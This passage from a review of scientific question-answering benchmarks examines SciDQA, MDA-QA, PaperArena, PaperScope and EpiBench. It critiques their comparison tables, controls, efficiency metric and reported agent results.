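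The same breakdown suggests that the figures matter less than intended. GPT-4o ranked the correct paper in the top three at most 57% of the time when it read the figure correctly, and still did so 46% of the time when it misread the figure. Picking three papers at random would succeed about 7% of the time. The wording of the question probably rules out most of the cited papers, for instance because only a few of them introduce a model or a dataset.

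In a control condition, the models received only the papers' titles and were told to reply "I don't know" if they could not answer. GPT-4's score fell from 28.5% to 7.5%, so it needed the text. Mistral 7B scored higher with the titles alone (22.0%) than with the papers (19.3%). Li and colleagues explain that models that followed the instruction less reliably guessed, and the judge credited answers that were only loosely relevant. The judge's agreement with human experts was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

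Each M3SciQA question involves two papers. The first is used to identify the second, which always contains the final answer, so the task is closest to finding a paper in a small collection. The models tested are now long out of date, but a more lasting limitation is that no single model does the whole task under the original procedure.

### SciDQA

*SCIDQA* (Singh, Sarkar and Cohan, 2024) took its questions from peer reviews of machine learning papers. Reviewers often ask authors to explain a choice or compare their method with earlier work, and the authors' replies are public on the OpenReview website. A language model extracted questions and replies, and two of the researchers went through 7,000 of them. They kept 2,937 that could be answered from the paper itself and rewrote them to make sense outside the review.

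These questions come from experts who had read the paper closely, which avoids the main criticism of QASPER. About 11% of them (some 320) also require information from another paper that the question mentions. The dataset replaces citation markers such as "[12]" with placeholders and adds the full references to the question, so that a model cannot find the answer just by searching for the marker.

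However, Singh and colleagues did not give models the cited papers when testing them on SciDQA. For the 320 questions that involve a cited paper, models had to answer from memory or from what the main paper said about it. The published scores therefore do not measure how well models combine information across papers.

The scores barely depend on whether the model has read the paper either. Three language models scored each answer for relevance, accuracy, completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o averaged 63.4 out of 100 when given only the question, 66.1 with the title and abstract, and 66.8 with the full paper. It may have learned the papers or their public reviews in training, or many of the questions may have a plausible general answer that the judges reward. A comparison with humans was too small to settle much. On 28 questions, one researcher's answers beat GPT-4's in 29% of cases and lost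 in 21%, and the rest were ties or cases where neither answer was good enough.

### A filter for questions that need several papers

Huang, Velcin and Kessaci (*Towards Multi-Document Question Answering in Scientific Literature*, 2025) argue that earlier datasets do not strictly require several papers. They point out that only 11% of SciDQA's questions need more than one paper, and that the final answer to multi-step questions like M3SciQA's is usually in one document. Their dataset, MDA-QA, has 6,804 questions that each draw on two or three machine learning papers.

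They started with the papers that Pramanick and colleagues had collected for SPIQA, and used citations to divide them into 4,172 small groups on related topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each group and wrote a total of 8,573 questions, each of which needed at least two papers from its group. A language model then tried to answer each question from each of its source papers separately. The researchers kept a question only if the reference answer was better than all of these attempts, which removed about a fifth of the questions.

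This is the control condition that QASPER and SPIQA lack, but it could pass questions that a single paper can answer. The prompt limited each single-paper attempt to one sentence, while the reference answers average 59 words, so an attempt could lose only for being short. The input to the model that compared the two also identified the reference answer. Better evidence comes from a manual check of 200 questions that had passed the filter. Expert reviewers found two with unclear wording and none that a single source paper could answer.

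Even so, a paper outside the group may answer the question. One MDA-QA question asks about the main approaches to differential privacy (a way of protecting personal data in training) in language models, and lists three source papers. A good survey article alone could answer it, and so could many other combinations of papers. If the model is given the three papers, the question is a sound test of whether it can combine them. It is a less fair test of search, because a search that returns different but equally good papers gets no credit.

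That problem affects the main results, which are about search. Huang and colleagues tested several standard methods that rank papers by shared words or similar meaning.

| Search method | Share of source papers in the top 10 | Questions with all source papers in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25), by passage | 35% | 12% |
| Similar meaning (BGE), by passage | 49% | 22% |
| Similar meaning (BGE), by paper | 51% | 27% |
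| The same, with citation links | 55% | 37% |

BM25's 12% is what one would expect if it found each of two papers independently, since 0.35<sup>2</sup> is about 0.12. The search that used citation links did better than the 30% that independence would predict. It represents each paper as a list of numbers and averages that list with the lists for the papers that cite it. This makes linked papers look more alike, so a search that finds one is more likely to find the others. But the researchers also used citation links to group the papers when writing the questions, so the method may help less with questions that arise in other ways.

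Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer the questions, first from memory and then with ten papers from the search. One word-overlap score rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and another only from 0.19 to 0.20. Given the problems with word overlap on QASPER and SPIQA, these scores are weak evidence that the answers improved. The experiment used a single search, so it did not test whether an agent could notice a missing paper and search again.

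### The task that was rare before late 2025

| Dataset | Questions | Papers an answer needs | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Genomics | 64 | Usually several | Finding |
| BioASQ | 4,721 after ten years | One or more | Finding (phase A), combining (phase B) or both (phase A+) |
| MedHop | 2,508 | Several abstracts | Combining |
| emrQA | Over 400,000 | None | None of the three |
| LitQA2 | 248 | One | Finding |
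| LAB-Bench | Over 2,400 | One at most | Finding, in the literature questions |
| ScholarQABench | 2,967 | Usually several | Finding and combining |
| M3SciQA | 1,452 | Two | Finding |
| SciDQA | 2,937 | One, or more for 11% | Combining, for that 11% |
| MDA-QA | 6,804 | Two or three | Finding and combining |

Throughout this period, some scientific benchmarks tested whether systems could find relevant papers. Tests of combining information from several papers were less common and often poorly controlled, but MedHop included one a year before PubMedQA appeared. When its abstracts are withheld, PubMedQA also tests search rather than combination, because each reference answer still comes from one paper.

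Few earlier datasets required a system to both find papers and combine information from them, especially with answers short enough to mark simply as right or wrong. ScholarQABench and MDA-QA have answers of a paragraph or more, and the main experiments on MDA-QA scored only the search. The closest exception is BioASQ's phase A+, where a list question may require items from several abstracts, but it doesn't require a system to open a full paper, read a figure or run a calculation. The claim of a gap is therefore fair for questions that need all of these steps at once, but too broad for search alone or the use of several papers alone. That error is easy to make when a comparison leaves out some of these datasets, as PaperArena's does.

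## October 2025: the comparison table that states the gap, checked

Papers that introduce a benchmark usually include a table comparing it with older ones, with a tick or a cross for each feature. The new benchmark is typically the only one with a tick in every column. Wang and colleagues published such a table with PaperArena in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The table below is the February version, with "yes" for a tick and "no" for a cross.

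| Dataset | Multi-step reasoning | Multimodal reading | Cross-paper integration | Use of databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | No | No | No | No |
| emrQA | No | No | Yes | No |
| QASPER | No | No | No | No |
| ArgSciChat | Yes | No | No | No |
| QASA | No | No | No | No |
| SPIQA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CharXiv | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PaperArena | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The October version also had a column for tool use, and CharXiv apparently had a cross for multi-step reasoning. The February version has no tool-use column, although the paper's title still describes PaperArena as a test of "tool-augmented" reasoning.

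### Localized questions and the need for tools

Wang and colleagues argue that older benchmarks are often limited to "localized tasks", such as explaining a concept from one paragraph or reading a value from a chart. They write that such tasks are too easy to test agents that use tools, because a modern language model can often do them without help.

This argument mixes a claim about difficulty with one about tools. The difficulty claim depends on the dataset and the year, and the paper gives no scores on the older datasets to support it. GPT-4o answered fewer than half of CharXiv's reasoning questions correctly in 2024, but by mid-2026 the best models beat the human score without tools.

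Whether a question needs tools depends mainly on what the benchmark supplies with it, not on how localized it is. LitQA2's questions are as localized as any, but they require a search. The seven older datasets supply the text or images a model needs, so they don't test tool use and wouldn't even if their questions were much harder.

If a tick means that the questions require tools, all seven should therefore get a cross for tool use. Wang and colleagues dropped the column that best supports their case.

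The crosses for cross-paper integration also hold for PubMedQA, QASPER, SPIQA, CharXiv, QASA and ArgSciChat, where no question requires more than one paper.

The crosses in the database column are also correct, though this column favors PaperArena because its database questions involve records of AI conference papers that Wang and colleagues assembled for the benchmark. Few older datasets would have anything similar.

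### The tick for emrQA

Apart from PaperArena, only emrQA has a tick for cross-paper integration. *emrQA* (Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset built from 2,425 clinical notes, such as hospital discharge summaries. The dataset contains no scientific papers, so the tick is wrong under that column heading.

A tick for using several documents of any kind would be easier to defend. One example question is "Is the patient's hypertension controlled?" The answer can change during treatment, so the evidence comes from lines in notes written at different times. However, emrQA has five subsets, and Pampari and colleagues describe only the one on heart disease as having several notes per patient, about five on average. That subset has 30,731 of the 455,837 question-answer pairs, or 6.7%. The share that requires several notes is probably smaller, because one note may be enough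 for many of these questions.

Most of the other questions are simple. *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun, 2020) examined the two largest subsets, which cover medications and relations, such as which treatment a patient received for which problem. It treats the task as finding a continuous passage in a single note. In samples of 50 questions from each subset, 96% of the medication answers and all of the relation answers contained the question's key phrase.

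This results from how a program built the question-answer pairs. The program inserted an annotated drug name into a question template and used the line around that name in the note as the answer, so a model can often find the line by searching for the name.

The questions are also repetitive. Yue and colleagues trained a model on 20% of the medication questions and another on 5% of the relation questions, and each did about as well as a model trained on the full subset.

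### The multi-step marks

The multi-step column is the least reliable, partly because it has no clear definition. Wang and colleagues describe multi-step reasoning as "sequential deduction" on complex theoretical problems. Their example requires an agent to derive a formula from a theorem and check it with code. By that standard, probably none of the older datasets should have a tick. If the term instead means any series of dependent inferences, some of the crosses are doubtful.

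The table marks QASPER with a cross, although many of its answers draw on several parts of a paper. Dasigi and colleagues report that 81.6% of the 7,993 answers cite text and that 446 of these also cite a figure or table. About 6,080 answers therefore cite only text, and 55.5% of them, about 3,370, cite several paragraphs. Adding the 446 answers that cite both text and a figure or table brings the number that draw on several parts of a paper to roughly 3,820, or 48% of the total.

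The 48% figure doesn't measure multi-step reasoning, because an answer can draw on several passages without linking them, and an answer found in one paragraph can require several steps. But at least some QASPER questions, such as the one about baselines, require linked steps.

The table's cross for QASA is harder to defend, because QASA's annotators reported that about half the answers required combining notes on the relevant passages.

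Even emrQA may have some multi-step questions. Pampari and colleagues found that 25.5% of its question templates involve an operation such as comparing or sorting. To answer one of these, a reader has to find the patient's lab results, compare them with the normal range and pick the most recent abnormal set. But only 53% of the question types have answers in the dataset, so the share of answerable questions that need such steps is unknown.

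Some of the ticks are also weakly supported. ArgSciChat may have one because it consists of conversations, but a follow-up question can depend on an earlier message and still take only one inference. SPIQA includes a task in which the model first finds the relevant figure and then answers, but those two steps come from the task's instructions, and the questions themselves may be simple. In their prompt for generating the questions, Pramanick and colleagues asked for a question to test whether a student can "interpret and understand the image well", but did not ask for several steps.

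Each of CharXiv's two marks is right for part of the benchmark. CharXiv has 9,292 descriptive questions and 2,323 reasoning questions. The October mark, apparently a cross, fits most of the descriptive questions, and the February tick fits the reasoning questions. The reasoning questions are only a fifth of the total, but developers such as Anthropic report their scores on them, so the tick is more useful to readers of those scores.

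The marks also conflict with each other. SPIQA has ticks for both multi-step reasoning and multimodal reading, while QASPER and QASA have crosses for both. Yet more than half of the 1,387 questions in SPIQA's three test sets come from those two datasets, 493 from QASPER and 228 from QASA.

### SPIQA's comparison table

Pramanick and colleagues made a similar mistake in their table comparing SPIQA with older scientific datasets. Two columns record whether the questions are based on a paper's full text and whether they are based on its figures and tables. Only SPIQA has ticks in both, and QASPER has crosses in both.

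Yet QASPER's annotators answered from the full text and could see every figure and table. Dasigi and colleagues report that 11.6% of the answers cite a figure or table. Their introduction gives 13%, which excludes the unanswerable questions. Pramanick and colleagues knew that some QASPER questions involve figures, because they searched for such questions to build one of their test sets.

The marks are inconsistent even if the columns are meant to describe what the question writers had read. Pramanick and colleagues stress that QASPER's writers had seen only titles and abstracts, which supports that reading, but ArgSciChat has a tick for full text even though the scientists who asked its questions had seen only the papers' titles. What the writers had read also doesn't determine what a model needs to answer their questions. Someone who has read only an abstract can ask how much compute a method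 needs, and the answer may be in a table.

Six of the seven older datasets in PaperArena's table, all but CharXiv, also appear in SPIQA's. PaperArena may have started from SPIQA's list, which would explain why a dataset of medical records is in a comparison of benchmarks on scientific papers. If so, it left out MedHop and BioASQ, two better examples of cross-document integration.

They are more careful in their text than in their table. They cite BioASQ and the papers behind LitQA and PaperQA2, and write only that "most existing works" are limited to single papers and tasks without tools. A reader who looks only at the table could conclude that no earlier benchmark went further.

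### Shares instead of ticks

Shares give a more accurate comparison than ticks and crosses. The table below leaves out the tool and database columns because none of the seven older datasets requires either.

| Dataset | Multi-step reasoning | Figures or tables | Several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Not counted; 21% of sampled items have numbers that the abstract does not interpret | None | None |
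| emrQA | Not counted; 25.5% of question templates involve an operation such as comparing or sorting | None | At most 6.7% of question-answer pairs, and these use clinical notes |
| QASPER | Not counted; about 48% of answers cite several pieces of evidence | 11.6% of answers | None |
| ArgSciChat | Not counted | None | None |
| QASA | Not counted; 49.6% of answers combine notes on the evidence | About 13% of questions, where they at least help | None |
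| SPIQA | Not counted | All questions, though in some they may only help | None |
| CharXiv | About 20% of questions (the reasoning questions) | All questions | None |
| PaperArena | 22% of questions | 33% of questions | 25% of questions |

Shares can also be misleading when the datasets differ in size. PaperArena's table gives QASPER a cross for multimodal reading and PaperArena a tick, but QASPER supplied SPIQA with 493 questions that involve figures or tables, while PaperArena has 261 such questions.

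A tick also doesn't distinguish questions that require an ability from questions where it only helps. QASPER's numbers come close to measuring a requirement, because annotators were told to cite text rather than a figure or table whenever the text was enough. Pramanick and colleagues applied a looser test to the questions they reused from QASPER and QASA, keeping those where a figure or table was "helpful". Most of the shares in the table come from what annotators or designers recorded, not from control conditions.

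A tick also doesn't show how much of an ability a question requires. A benchmark could get the same tick for joining facts from two adjacent paragraphs as for following a result through four papers. Researchers could report the number of documents or dependent steps per question, but most of these datasets don't include that count.

In PaperArena, Wang and colleagues count 170 multi-step, 261 multimodal, 194 cross-paper and 159 database questions. These add up to 784, the size of the benchmark, so each question is in only one category. But the abilities overlap. Their example of a cross-paper question asks for a percentage improvement over a result in a cited paper. The agent has to find the cited paper, read a number from each paper and do the calculation, which is multi-step reasoning by most definitions. The true share of multi-step questions is therefore probably well above the 22% labeled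 that way, and some questions in the other categories may also need a second paper.

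## 2025 to 2026: PaperArena's questions, tools and results

PaperArena gives an agent a question and one paper as a PDF, and the agent has to fetch anything else with tools. Wang and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 13 October 2025, with results for nine language models. The benchmark fills the gap in their comparison table only if models need tools to answer its questions and, for some questions, a second paper as well.

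### From 14,435 papers to 784 questions

Wang and colleagues started with 14,435 open-access AI papers published in 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each paper 20 yes/no labels for its influence, field, method and type of evaluation. The distance between two papers is the number of labels on which they differ.

The researchers used these distances to choose 100 papers. They picked 50 typical papers with a method called K-medoids clustering, which looks for the papers *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>50</sub> that make the sum

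Σ<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*k*</sub> *d*(*i*, *c*<sub>*k*</sub>)

as small as possible. Here *d* is the distance and *i* runs over all 14,435 papers, so every paper in the collection should have a chosen paper close to it. They then added 50 papers from sparse regions, one at a time. For each remaining paper, a program found the distance to the nearest paper already chosen, and it took the paper for which this distance was largest. A paper that differs from its nearest chosen neighbor on seven labels goes in ahead of one that differs on three.

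The selected papers cover more of the field than a random sample, in which a few popular topics would dominate. But half of them are unusual by design, so a PaperArena score does not estimate how well an agent would do on a typical AI paper. The search for isolated papers may also select a disproportionate number that GPT-4o-mini labeled wrongly, because a wrong label can make an ordinary paper look isolated.

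A language model then drafted the questions. It received a paper in sections and a pool of example tool chains, and wrote a question, an answer and the tool chain needed to reach that answer. In the prompt, Wang and colleagues asked for questions that a model could not answer by "direct reasoning", and described hard questions as those needing four or more tool calls in sequence. They ran each proposed chain and checked whether its outputs supported the answer. They also removed phrases such as "According to the abstract", which reveal where to look, and put the answers in a standard format. Experts reviewed and rewrote the drafts, and 784 questions remained, each with what the researchers consider its minimal tool chain. Of these, 126 are multiple-choice, 373 have a short answer and 285 require a paragraph.

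The October 2025 and February 2026 versions of the PaperArena paper differ on how the questions were drafted. In one, a single model wrote 1,215 question-answer pairs, while in the other, three models wrote 2,875 drafts. Both versions end with 784 questions and the same headline scores, so the benchmark seems not to have changed. But the filtering was fairly light if it kept 784 of 1,215 drafts, and heavy if it kept 784 of 2,875. The number of models also matters because questions may favor the model that wrote them. An appendix names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the question writer, and it also came first in the results. Gemini may have had the same advantage in SPIQA.

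### One question, call by call

The platform, PaperArena-Hub, has eight tools. In an example in the appendix, Paper X has a table in which its method beats one by Liu et al. (2024), and the agent has to find the original result in the cited paper, Y, and check the claim. The annotated tool chain for this example has six calls.

1. The PDF parser converts paper X into text, tables and figures that the model can read.
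2. The table analyzer takes a question about the table in paper X and returns the two results.
3. The cross-reference searcher takes the citation "Liu et al." and returns the title, abstract and web address of paper Y.
4. The web searcher looks for paper Y.
5. The context retriever searches paper Y for the passages closest in meaning to a query, which helps to locate the result.
6. The table analyzer reads the result from the table in paper Y.

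The agent then compares the numbers. Suppose paper X reports 84 for its own method and 80 for Liu's. If paper Y reports 80, the claim holds. If it reports 85 for the same test, paper X has understated the score of Liu's method and the claim is false.

The remaining tools are a figure analyzer that answers questions about images, a code executor that runs Python, and a database querier that searches records of conference papers. If the question had asked for a percentage improvement, the chain would probably have ended with the code executor.

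The six-call chain omits a necessary call. The web searcher returns only snippets and addresses, so the agent needs a seventh call to parse the PDF of paper Y before it can search the text or read a table. The fourth call may also be unnecessary, because the third already returned an address. If an agent took the more sensible route, its calls would not match the annotated chain.

The number of calls also depends on the platform. Many current models can read a PDF directly, including its tables, and would not need a parser, a table analyzer or a context retriever for this question. They would open paper X, find paper Y and open it, so a question that PaperArena classes as hard because of its long chain of tool calls could take two or three calls on another platform, though the comparison itself would be no easier.

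### The efficiency measure

Wang and colleagues score each answer as right or wrong, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also measure how closely the agent kept to the minimal chain. If *E* is the chain of calls that the agent made and *M* is the minimal chain, then

efficiency = |*E* ∩ *M*| / |*E*|.

Efficiency is the share of an agent's tool calls that also appear in the minimal chain. An agent that makes ten calls, five of which are in the minimal chain, has an efficiency of 50%. The reported figure is the average over all questions.

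This efficiency measure is a form of precision and doesn't account for recall. An agent that parses the paper, skips the other five calls and guesses has an efficiency of 100%. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. The table below gives figures for some systems on the PaperArena leaderboard. In the multi-agent systems, a manager model plans the work for other agents, while in the single-agent systems one agent does everything.

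| System | Accuracy | Calls per question | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD candidates | 83.5% | 6.5 | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, multi-agent | 38.8% | 8.6 | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single agent | 36.1% | 9.8 | 41.2% |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high, single agent | 33.9% | 10.6 | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, single agent | 23.5% | 7.2 | 36.9% |
| Kimi K2, single agent | 22.3% | 12.9 | 23.6% |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct made the fewest calls of any system and was slightly more efficient than o4-mini-high, but its accuracy was ten points lower. It may have made fewer calls because it stopped sooner on questions it had not solved.

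Multiplying the average number of calls by the average efficiency gives a rough estimate of how many calls in the minimal chain were made per question. The estimate is about 4.9 for the PhD candidates, 3.9 for the best Gemini system and 2.7 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct. The agents therefore seem to have left out necessary calls, which the efficiency measure does not penalize, as well as making the unnecessary ones that Wang and colleagues emphasize.

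### Results from 2025

The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the multi-agent setup, got 304 of the 784 questions right, or 38.78%. The same setup scored 37.37% with o4-mini-high and 36.73% with Claude Sonnet 4. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, or more if results on questions about the same paper are correlated, so the order of these three could be due to chance. All nine models scored about three to five points higher in the multi-agent setup than alone.

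On the 249 hard questions, the best system scored 18.47%. The paper reports results as percentages for each answer format, which can be converted to whole numbers of questions. The same conversion works for the scores of the three computer science PhD candidates who answered a subset of 200 questions, 63 of them hard.

| Answer format, hard questions only | Gemini 2.5 Pro, multi-agent | PhD candidates |
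|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 9 of 27 | 5 of 7 |
| Short answer | 18 of 82 | 15 of 22 |
| Paragraph | 19 of 140 | 28 of 34 |
| All | 46 of 249 (18.5%) | 48 of 63 (76.2%) |

If the multiple-choice questions have four options each, random guessing would get about seven of the 27 right, so getting nine right is little evidence of skill.

More than half of the hard questions call for a paragraph as the answer, compared with about a quarter of the easy and medium ones. The best system did worst on paragraph answers, but the difference in format explains only a small part of its drop from 48.2% on the easy and medium questions. If the hard questions had the same mix of formats as the rest, the system would have scored about 22% on them.

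Scoring errors by the judge, GPT-4o, do not seem to be the cause either. Wang and colleagues had people independently score the answers to the 200-question subset. GPT-4o's scores matched theirs on 98.5% of Gemini's answers and 98.0% of the PhD candidates' answers.

The candidates had 16 hours over two days, and could use web search, Python and GPT-4o. That is about five minutes per question for someone who does all 200, or about 14 if the three divide the questions between them. Their 83.5% is a score for people with an AI assistant, and their tools differed from the agents'. The score is mainly useful as a check on the benchmark. People can find the reference answer to at least five-sixths of the questions in the subset, so faulty questions cannot account for most of the agents' errors. The subset has almost the same share of hard questions as the whole benchmark, so the 45-point gap is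 a reasonable estimate for the models of the time.

Some of the settings may have held those models back. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 40 steps per question but capped output at 4,096 tokens, a small limit for reasoning models, which usually use part of their output to think before they answer. When the researchers ran each question several times and took the most common answer, scores rose for every model tested, though each extra attempt helped less than the last and the cost grew almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

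There appear to be no published PaperArena scores for models released in 2026. The leaderboard lists only the nine original models, the newest of which date from July 2025, and a mirror of Wang and colleagues' GitHub code page, copied in March, shows no news after October 2025. The 38.78% is therefore a historical result, not a measure of what agents can do now. Other benchmarks give only indirect evidence of how newer models would perform. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) reported in its spring update that Claude Opus 4.7 led AstaBench with 58.0%, but AstaBench covers other tasks and its scores cannot be converted into PaperArena scores.

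### What the agents did with their tools

Wang and colleagues compared the tool calls Gemini 2.5 Pro made as a single agent with those in the minimal chains. It ran code more than five times as often as the chains require and searched the web more than twice as often. It called the PDF parser almost exactly as often as required. The researchers conclude that the agent prefers general-purpose tools and writes code by trial and error.

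The comparison puts the agent at a disadvantage because whoever writes a minimal chain already knows where the answer is, while the agent has to find it. A search that rules out the wrong paper is useful even though it is not in the chain. Programmers also normally run code, read the error message and run a corrected version. Opening a given PDF involves no such uncertainty, which may be why the number of parser calls matched. Even the PhD candidates, who were right five times out of six, had an efficiency of only 75.5%, which is a fairer target than 100%.

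In a further experiment, the researchers put the minimal chain for each question in the single agent's prompt. The single agent then did better than the multi-agent system, which had to make its own plan. They take the difference as a measure of how much poor planning hurts performance. On questions that need more tools, accuracy still fell and the share of wasted calls still rose, which they attribute to mistakes in using the tools, such as passing the wrong parameters.

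Besides a plan, a chain gives the agent clues about where to find the answer. A call to the cross-reference searcher shows that the answer depends on a cited paper, and a final call to the table analyzer shows that it is in a table. The chain in the appendix's example even names the citation and the table in paper X. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing where to look. The database tool that Khoeurn and colleagues studied similarly combined two kinds of help, since it both translated requests and revealed the names of tables. One could separate the effect of the plan from that of the clues by giving the agent the location of the evidence in plain words, without the list of calls, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

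Wang and colleagues also sorted five models' faulty and unnecessary tool calls into four types. The table shows each type as a share of all such calls by single agents.

| Model | Wrong parameters | Steps in an impossible order | Repeated work | Tool failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 23% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 23% | 39% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 25% | 37% | 16% |
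| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 35% | 31% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 39% | 28% | 19% | 14% |

An agent passes a wrong parameter when, for example, it gives a database a year instead of a month. It takes steps in an impossible order when it tries to analyze a figure before parsing the paper. Repeated work includes parsing the same PDF twice, and a tool failure is a valid call that doesn't work, for instance because of a network error. The two open Qwen models made more parameter and ordering errors, while the commercial models more often fetched information they already had.

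These are shares of faulty calls, not of wrong answers, and some types of fault do more harm than others. Parsing a PDF twice wastes time but does not make the answer wrong, whereas a failed search for the cited paper may make the question unanswerable. Wang and colleagues infer from the last column that the tools are reliable and not the main bottleneck, but the shares do not show what fraction of tool calls fail or how many questions the agents failed as a result. None of the types covers an agent that makes every call correctly and then misreads a table or draws the wrong conclusion, so the analysis cannot show how many errors come from reading and reasoning rather than from tools.

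### Whether the questions require tools and a second paper

The number of questions that need a second paper is uncertain. Wang and colleagues put 194 questions (25%) in their cross-paper category and 159 in their database category. An appendix lists four groups of the same sizes, but two have different names. There, the 194 are labeled "browsing" questions, which require searching the web or databases, and the 159 are labeled "coding" questions, which are about numerical problems. These are almost certainly the same questions under other labels. A question that requires looking up an unfamiliar technique on the web would count as browsing without needing a second paper. The true share could therefore be well below 25%, or well above it if many questions in the other groups also need a second paper.

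PaperArena reports no run without tools and no run limited to the first paper. Its evidence that the questions require both tools and other papers is that the prompt asked for such questions, the annotated chains lead to the answers, and experts reviewed the result. A working chain does not rule out a shorter route to the answer, and Min and colleagues found shorter routes for most of the HotpotQA questions they checked.

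A model could answer the question about Liu et al. by reading only paper X, which prints both results in a table to support its claim to be better. If the model answered that the claim is correct, it would be right whenever paper X quotes the rival result accurately, and papers probably do this most of the time. The low scores do not rule out such shortcuts, because an agent may have found some of its correct answers this way and failed on the questions that do need another paper.

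Some indirect evidence suggests that many multimodal questions can't be answered from a figure's caption. Neither Qwen model can see images, so the platform has GPT-4o expand the captions for them. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 12.5% on the multimodal questions, compared with 40.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the gap on browsing questions was much smaller (31.2% against 40.6%). However, the category scores don't match the overall results. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's category scores average 23.4% when weighted by the number of questions, but its reported accuracy is 30.0%. The analysis may have counted some questions in several categories or used a different set of runs, so only the large differences are worth interpreting.

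Three runs without tools would answer most of what remains open. The first would give the model only the question, to show how much it can guess or remember. The second would add the full content of the first paper, including figures and tables. Apart from lucky guesses, any question the model then answered correctly would need neither tools nor a second paper. The third would provide every paper in the reference solution. If the model's score rose to near the human level, the main difficulty would be finding and opening papers. If it stayed near 39%, the main difficulty would be reading and combining them, and better tools would not help much.

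Until someone runs the missing controls, PaperArena is good evidence that the agents of 2025 did much worse than people with an assistant on a set of mostly answerable questions about AI papers. But it is weak evidence about cross-document integration, which *EpiBench* (2026) still describes as poorly covered by existing tests. The data is available for download, so other researchers could run the controls. They would have to include the run with only the question to check for memorization, because a model trained in 2026 may have read the 2025 papers, the questions and the reference answers.

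## 2026: benchmarks that require several papers

It is unclear how many of PaperArena's questions need a second paper, because nobody has published a run that withholds the second paper. Five benchmarks from 2026 provide better evidence of how many papers an answer requires. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, also compared AI tools with a published review of 102 articles. An agent that needs several papers has to find them, read them and combine what they report, and these studies differ on which step fails most often.

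### Questions about groups of AI papers

Xiong, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built *PaperScope*, a benchmark of 2,400 questions about AI conference papers. To group related papers, they had a language model list each paper's datasets, methods, figures, limitations and other features. A program then linked papers with similar features and picked groups by following random paths through the links. For each of the 1,000 reasoning questions, computer science graduate students chose evidence from figures and tables in several papers from a group, then wrote a question that depends on it. The other 1,400 ask for the papers on a topic, a summary of several papers, or a solution to a technical problem. A language model drafted these and experts checked them.

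Of the questions, 200 have one supporting paper, 800 have two to four, and 1,400 have five or more. M3SciQA's questions each involve two papers. But Xiong and colleagues don't report testing whether agents can still answer a question when one of its supporting papers is withheld, so some questions may need fewer papers than are listed.

The main test uses 200 questions and a collection of 202 papers, which the agent can search and open. Half of the questions are reasoning questions, for which the agent's answer must match the reference answer exactly. GPT-5 does most of the grading of summaries and solutions. On topic questions, the agent earns credit for the share of relevant papers it finds.

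Grok 4 came first of 16 systems with 40.95 out of 100, followed by Kimi K2 with 30.38. Grok 4 got 36 of the 100 reasoning questions right and no other system got more than 13, but 12 of the 16 scored between 40 and 57 on summaries. A system can therefore get a respectable total from its summaries while answering hardly any of the questions that have a definite answer. GPT-5.1 got none of the reasoning questions right, but several models could not call the tools reliably, so a zero may reflect failed tool calls rather than poor reading.

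Removing the images cut the number of correct answers to the reasoning questions from 71 to 13 across six systems, and from 36 to 5 for Grok 4. Most of these questions require reading images as well as text.

In another control condition, the agent received the supporting papers through a tool, so it did not have to search. Scores rose but stayed low, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that reasoning across papers is the main difficulty. However, they describe this tool as returning parsed text, while the usual tool also returns images. If the images were missing, that could explain the low scores. Replacing the local search with a web search lowered scores substantially, because agents often missed the right papers and answered from memory.

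*EpiBench* contains 102 series of linked questions, called episodes, most with four to six questions. For the early questions, the agent must find particular figures or tables in different papers. For the last, it must combine the evidence it has already collected, without access to its tools. GPT-5.2 drafted the episodes from a pool of 485 papers on computer vision and machine learning. Five annotators with doctorates then rewrote the final question, all the questions or the whole episode in 86% of cases. They also checked that every paper contributes evidence to the final answer.

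An episode counts as a success only if every answer is right. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 39.6% of all episodes and 29.23% of the hard ones. Two experts with doctorates completed 85.1% of episodes using the same tools. GPT-5.2 also graded the answers, but human judges agreed with all its verdicts on a sample of answers from all the models.

GPT-5.2 looks worse under the all-or-nothing rule than it does question by question. It answered 87.6% of the earlier questions and 59.4% of the final ones correctly. If its errors were independent, it would complete a five-question episode with probability 0.876<sup>4</sup> × 0.594, or about 35%, which is close to the actual result. The overall scores are a safer basis for comparing models than the scores on hard episodes, because the hard-episode percentages imply 65 episodes for GPT-5.2 and 49 for one of the Qwen models, although the benchmark has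 63.

The agents completed many more episodes when they could use tools on the final question, so part of the difficulty comes from the ban on tools. The ban is reasonable for a test of memory, but researchers can reopen a paper if they forget a number.

*EpiBench* also records which figures and tables an agent opened. GPT-5.2 opened 86% of the evidence the annotators considered necessary for the questions it got right, about the same as the experts' 87%. GLM-4.5V opened only 29%, so it must have reached many of its correct answers by guessing, remembering or finding the information elsewhere.

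The *EpiBench* paper claims that PaperArena rarely requires an agent to use several figures or tables together. This is plausible because PaperArena's multimodal and cross-paper questions are separate categories, but the *EpiBench* paper gives no count to support it, and its comparison table credits PaperArena with both cross-paper and multimodal integration. The table also marks PaperArena as lacking proactive search. This is easier to defend because PaperArena always supplies the first paper, while many *EpiBench* episodes start from a citation or an indirect description.

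### Mixed benchmarks

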